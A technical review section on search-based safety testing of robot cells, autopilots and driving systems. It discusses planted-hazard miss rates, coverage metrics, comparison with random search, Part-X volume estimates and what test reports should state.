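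Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, propose a similar division of labour for control policies trained by reinforcement learning. They first apply a model checker to a simplified model, then use a risk-guided search to look for violations that may be missing from the model. They note that the quality of the simplified model and gaps in the recorded runs used to build it limit the model checker's guarantees.

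### Listing test conditions instead of dangerous sequences

A simple model can also generate a complete set of test conditions without predicting which ones are dangerous. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) does this for an aircraft's autopilot. The engineer specifies which combinations of sensor faults the tests must cover. A model checker generates a scenario for each combination, and a detailed simulation runs it. Only the model checker uses simplified flight dynamics, so the simplification affects which scenarios are tested but not the result of each test.

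The tests covered faults in the sensors for vertical speed and airspeed, separately and together, with five levels of noise and two rates of gradual failure. The autopilot met all four performance requirements at the lowest noise level but missed two of them at the next. A version with three copies of each sensor and a majority vote met all four even with one faulty copy per group.

For the autopilot without spare sensors, every verdict matched the one from conventional simulation of the same faults. The method reduced manual work and guaranteed coverage, but it revealed no new hazards.

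That guarantee applies only to the conditions the engineer specified. The tests show that the autopilot begins to fail between the first two noise levels, but not at exactly what level. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), an earlier description of the same workflow, notes that one abstract scenario can correspond to infinitely many concrete ones. Bozzano and colleagues' method does not search the concrete scenarios for violations, so a tester who wants the worst version of a scenario still has to search for it in simulation.

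## How to test whether a search has missed a worse hazard

When a search ends without finding a severe violation, a tester cannot tell from its log whether one exists. The tester can learn more by running the same search on a model with a known hazard and by comparing the search's results with those of other methods.

### Planting hazards and counting misses

The most direct check is to plant a flaw and measure how often the search misses it. In the sensor-mat cell that Huck and colleagues built, MCTS missed the hazard in one of ten searches and random search missed it in four.

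Ten searches give only a rough estimate of a miss rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent for 1 miss in 10, and from about 12 to 74 per cent for 4 in 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between two equally good methods. For these results the p-value is about 0.30, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true miss rates were 10 and 40 per cent, a tester would need about 38 searches per method for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

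Over all six workplaces, the totals of 1 miss and 7 misses in 60 searches each give a p-value of about 0.06. Huck and colleagues also report that MCTS needed significantly fewer iterations in every workplace, but their standard deviations only partly support this. In the sensor-mat cell, the averages differ by 72 iterations with a standard error of about 49, and only two of the six workplaces show a difference of more than two standard errors. The better evidence is that MCTS needed fewer iterations on average in all six. If the methods were equally fast, one of them would be faster in all six workplaces only about once in 32 times.

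A result with no misses is also uncertain. As with restarts, if the true miss rate is m, the chance that n searches all find the hazard is (1 − m)ⁿ. If ten searches all find it, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To put the rate below 5 per cent with the same confidence, a tester needs 59 searches without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one search misses, the tester needs 93 searches in total.

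| Miss rate to rule out | Searches needed, with no misses | Time at 1.6 seconds per run | Time at 3.6 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 1.6 hours | 9 days |
| 10% | 29 | 4 hours | 23 days |
| 5% | 59 | 8 hours | 47 days |
| 1% | 299 | 43 hours | 239 days |

(The times assume 320 runs per search, one after another. The run lengths are those of the robot-cell experiments and of AV-Fuzzer's tests on Apollo.)

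Each of Huck and colleagues' workplaces had one planted hazard, so their counts don't show how often a search finds a mild violation and misses a severe one. To measure that, a tester has to plant both in the same workplace. In the sensor-mat cell, a tester could do this just by setting the force limit slightly below the force of the right-hand collision, near the robot's base. That collision would become a mild violation, and the left-hand one would remain severe. The search that got stuck on the right would then have counted as a success.

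For this test, each search should use its full budget instead of stopping at the first violation. The tester can then report separate miss rates for searches that found nothing and searches that found only the mild hazard.

### Why planted hazards may be too easy

In Huck and colleagues' study, people who had not worked on the method designed and built the workplaces, so that the hazards would not be too easy to find. This reduces one source of bias, but planted hazards still differ from real ones. People can plant only flaws they can think of, and they will make sure the simulated worker can reach each flaw with the available actions before the run ends. A real hazard may not be reachable within those limits. The real hazards that remain after engineers have reviewed a design are also likely to be the less obvious ones.

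A measured miss rate therefore applies to hazards about as hard to reach as the planted one. To see how quickly the search gets worse, a tester can plant versions that are progressively harder to reach, for example by extending the left side of the sensor mat until only a narrow gap remains. A long random search can measure how rare each version is. In the original cell, about one random run in 350 reached the hazard. If only one in 10,000 did, random search would find it in about 3 per cent of 320-run searches, and the tester could see how much better the guided search does.

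### Comparing with random search and a full grid

On the real model, where nobody knows the hazards, a tester can give random search the same budget as the guided search. If random search reaches a higher score, the guided search did not find the worst behaviour. If it doesn't, the comparison shows little, since random search also misses rare hazards.

A full grid gives a firmer answer, but only for a problem small enough to simulate in full. In the robot cell, a tester could leave out the upper-body movements and let the worker change direction only every second step. That leaves 6⁴ = 1,296 walks, which would take about 35 minutes to simulate. The results could show whether the worker can come into dangerous contact at either end of the mat just by walking, and whether the guided search finds the worse of the two. The grid would miss any hazard that requires leaning or changing direction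 after a single step.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, used such a grid to test multi-objective searches, which keep several scores separate. They mainly tested an industrial automated parking function, in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian started walking. The two scores were how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast the car was moving when it was closest.

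Sorokin and colleagues divided each input's range into 25 values and simulated all 15,625 combinations, which took about 43 hours. They then measured how well each search had covered the failures on the grid:

CID = (1/|Z|) Σ d_z

Z is the set of failing grid points, and d_z is the distance from a failing point z to the nearest failure that the search found. A lower score means better coverage. In one illustration, the failures lie in two separate regions. A search that finds many failures in one region and none in the other scores 0.237, while one that covers both scores 0.084.

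They compared random search with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of trial points towards good results. They also tested a version of NSGA-II that rewarded tests for differing from earlier ones and regularly added new random candidates. Each method had 2,000 runs per search and ten repetitions. Three versions of the safety rule, from loose to strict, made failures progressively rarer.

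| Safety rule | Failing grid points | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 558 | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 90 | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 62 | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the best average coverage under every rule. Its advantage over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loose and medium rules but not under the strict one. Its advantage over the version with diversity was significant only under the loose rule. On a second system, which classifies handwritten digits, random search did significantly better than all three alternatives under every rule.

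Choosing a search by the number of failures it finds can mean choosing the one with worse coverage. In one pair of searches under the loose rule, NSGA-II found 429 failures that were close together, while random search found 89 spread across the failing region.

Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason: with two scores, the best possible trade-offs between them normally form a line, while the failures fill an area. A multi-objective search that works perfectly therefore ends up on the line and leaves most of the area unexplored.

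This does not show that random search is better at finding the worst hazard. CID counts every failing point equally, so a search gets a poor value if it concentrates on the most severe failures, as its scoring is designed to make it do. The failures were also fairly common. Even under the strict rule, 0.4 per cent of the grid failed, so 2,000 random runs should find about eight failures. If only one behaviour in a million failed, the same number of runs would almost certainly find none. Random search's advantage had already shrunk as failures became rarer.

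*TESTNAV* (2026) reports a result in favour of multi-objective search. It tests how combinations of disturbances degrade a system and measures how quickly a search finds the full set of best trade-offs, which is known in advance. Where there were many such trade-offs, multi-objective search scored 0.704, local search with restarts 0.557, and random search 0.510. Multi-objective search is designed to find the set used as the target in this test, whereas Sorokin and colleagues measured coverage of all failures.

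Sorokin and colleagues warn that a reliable grid may be hard to build with more than three inputs or with slow simulations, and they could not confirm that theirs had caught every failing region. With 25 start times spread over five seconds, neighbouring values are about 0.2 seconds apart, so the grid could miss a hazard that needs more exact timing.

### Trying a second risk measure

A search and its random baseline can both use a measure that ranks the wrong runs highest. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) acknowledge in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that relying on a single measure introduces bias, and they suggest evaluating several.

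The test that needs the least computation is to rescore runs that the simulator has already completed. If the program stored positions, speeds and forces, it can calculate a new measure without further simulation. In the earlier example, multiplying closeness by the force of a possible impact moved the fast pass above the permitted contact in the ranking. A reversal like this identifies a run that deserves follow-up, but it doesn't prove that the pass leads to a hazard.

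Rescoring covers only behaviours that the first search tried, so the tester has to run a new search with the second measure to see what it would have found. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) shows that the choice of measure can greatly affect how often a search finds a violation. For one requirement, searches with a manually defined measure found a violation 40 per cent of the time and searches with an automatically generated one found it every time. For another, the manual measure succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the automatic one 4 per cent.

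If both searches put the same behaviours at the top, the tester can be somewhat more confident in the ranking. But the two measures may share a weakness. Minimum distance and time to collision both ignore how hard the impact would be, so agreement between them is not evidence about severity. Pairing a measure of closeness with one of force or impact speed is more informative. A violation may exist even if searches using both measures fail to find it. For one requirement in the 2022 comparison, no search using either measure found a violation, but another version of the search found one 6 per cent of the time.

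### Looking at where the searches end

Suppose 20 searches with different seeds all end with a contact at about 95 per cent of the force limit. They may all have settled on the same near-miss and missed a worse collision, or 95 per cent may be the most force this robot can exert.

A first check is to compare the behaviours that produced the scores. If workers approach from different sides, touch different parts of the robot and still never exceed 95 per cent, something in the system probably limits the force. If all 20 workers make the same movement, the result is harder to interpret. The searches may have settled on the same near-miss, but a safe system can also have a single worst behaviour that every good search finds.

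The tester can then block the near-miss, for example by extending the sensor mat on the right, and search again. The tester can also start the worker on the other side of the cell. If a higher score appears elsewhere, the earlier searches had settled on a local optimum. If the scores fall and stay low, the near-miss is more likely to be the true maximum, although the new searches could still have missed a rare hazard.

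Planting a severe hazard elsewhere in the same model tests whether the near-miss draws searches away from it. If most searches still end at the 95 per cent near-miss, their agreement on the original model is poor evidence that it is safe. If nearly all find the planted hazard, they would probably also have found any hazard in the original model that was similarly hard to find, though perhaps not harder ones.

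The best evidence that a search has found the real maximum comes from outside the search. The contact-force estimate from ISO/TS 15066 gives the highest possible force if the tester knows the robot's top speed and the largest mass that can be involved. If a reliable controller caps the speed and the resulting estimate is 95 per cent of the limit, no behaviour can exceed that figure, including those that nobody simulated. This argument is only as reliable as the contact estimate and the controller.

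### Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, developed a search that also estimates how much of the input space may still contain violations. It works with robustness values, which are negative when a run breaks the requirement, and proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the whole input space as one box and simulate a small set of inputs spread across it.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimization, to the results.
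3. Add a few runs where the model expects the lowest robustness.
4. Classify the box as satisfying the requirement if even its lowest plausible value is above zero, and as violating it if even its highest plausible value is below zero.
5. If neither applies, cut the box into smaller ones and repeat the process in each.

The lowest plausible value is the minimum of ŷ − 1.96s across the box, where ŷ is the predicted robustness and s its standard error. If the worst point in a box has a prediction of 3 and a standard error of 1, the result is 1.04 and the box counts as satisfying. With a standard error of 2, the result is −0.92, so the algorithm divides the box and runs more simulations there.

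The algorithm continues to assign some runs to classified boxes, mostly where the model predicts the highest probability of a violation, and reopens a box if the new results contradict its classification. At the end, it divides the volume in which the models predict a violation by the total volume.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that steers an F-16 fighter away from the ground. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. To meet the safety requirement, the aircraft had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds. They repeated the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 runs per search, and gave random search the same total number of runs.

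| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X: searches with a violation, of 50 | Random: searches with a violation, of 50 | Lowest altitude found by Part-X (feet) | Estimated violating inputs per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | −38.5 | 687 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 4.9 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 | 4.2 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 3.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 |
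| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, a violation exists, but 46 of the 50 Part-X searches missed it. In 250,000 runs, random search got no lower than 0.07 feet (about two centimetres) above the ground. At 2,338.5 feet, the best Part-X search ended at almost the same height, and nobody found a violation.

The estimated volume barely differs between these two cases, falling only from 3.3 to 3.1 per million. The trend across the table is more helpful, because in every row the lowest altitude is within about 0.1 feet of the starting altitude minus 2,338.4 feet. This pattern suggests that the searches came close to the true worst case each time, and that the system becomes safe at a starting altitude between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet. A tester can look for a similar pattern in a robot cell by changing one property, such as the stopping time, in small steps.

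At 2,338.5 feet, the upper confidence limit for the share of inputs that cause a violation is about 9 per million. Pedrielli and colleagues let the tester decide whether such a figure is acceptable. If it isn't, the search can continue in the boxes most likely to contain a violation. The limit is calculated from all 50 searches together, so a single run of Part-X will not produce it.

The mathematical guarantee limits the volume that the algorithm may classify wrongly, with a stated probability. It assumes that:

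- the input space is bounded
- robustness stays within finite limits and varies smoothly within each of a set of regions
- the settings that describe how quickly robustness varies are known
- the first runs in a box produce a model that predicts held-out results well

The assumption that the settings are known is the hardest to meet, because a tester has to estimate them from the same runs. If a hazard lies in a narrow gap between simulated inputs, the surrounding runs may look smooth and safe. The model will then predict with low uncertainty that the gap is safe too, and the algorithm may classify the box as satisfying the requirement.

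The volume also weights all inputs equally, so it is not the probability of an accident. Norden and colleagues estimate that probability with a model of normal traffic, and put the failure rate of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, at one in 1,250 miles. Neither figure measures how severe the worst failure is. But Part-X can estimate the volume where robustness falls below any chosen negative value, so a tester who has found a mild violation can estimate how much of the input space may contain a severe one.

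Pedrielli and colleagues suggest also using Part-X on the runs from any other search, with no new simulations. Part-X divides the space into boxes and classifies them from those runs. Boxes with too few runs remain undecided, which shows where the search did little testing. The inputs have to be numbers, such as walking speed or part position, so the method does not directly fit the robot cell's sequences of separate actions. It also needs many runs. At the 30 initial runs per box used for the F-16, a search of 320 runs could fill only about ten boxes.

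### What a test report should state

For their 2023 study *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden that work on automated driving. They found that every approach to identifying critical scenarios had its own weaknesses and that criteria for judging the results were hard to define. They recommend combining approaches. A reader can compare results from different searches only if each report describes how the search worked and when it stopped.

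| Item | What to state | Example: MCTS in the sensor-mat cell |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measure | The formula, including how it scores runs without contact | Contact force as a share of the limit; without contact, the estimated force reduced with distance and capped at 1 |
| Safety limit | The rule that defines a violation, with its source | Contact above the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the body region |
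| Budget | Runs per search and length of each run | 320 runs of eight actions, 1.6 seconds each |
| Seeds | Number of searches and the result of each | Ten searches, one without a violation |
| Stopping rule | What ends a run and what ends a search | A run ends at the first unsafe state or after eight actions; the iteration count stops at the first violation |
| Distinct hazards | How many, and what counts as different | One planted hazard |
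| Worst severity | The highest value found, and whether the search continued past the limit | The force at the first unsafe state, which may not be the highest possible |

If every search stopped at its first violation, the highest force in the log is only a lower bound on the worst case. A report should also list the highest-scoring runs that stayed within the limit, with a short description of each behaviour. In the sensor-mat cell, such a list would have given an engineer a good reason to check the other end of the mat.

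If the tester planted hazards, the report should give the miss rate with its confidence interval and how often random search found the same hazards. "No violation in ten searches of 320 runs" is more useful when the reader also knows that the same search missed a planted hazard in one of ten attempts, so its true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent.
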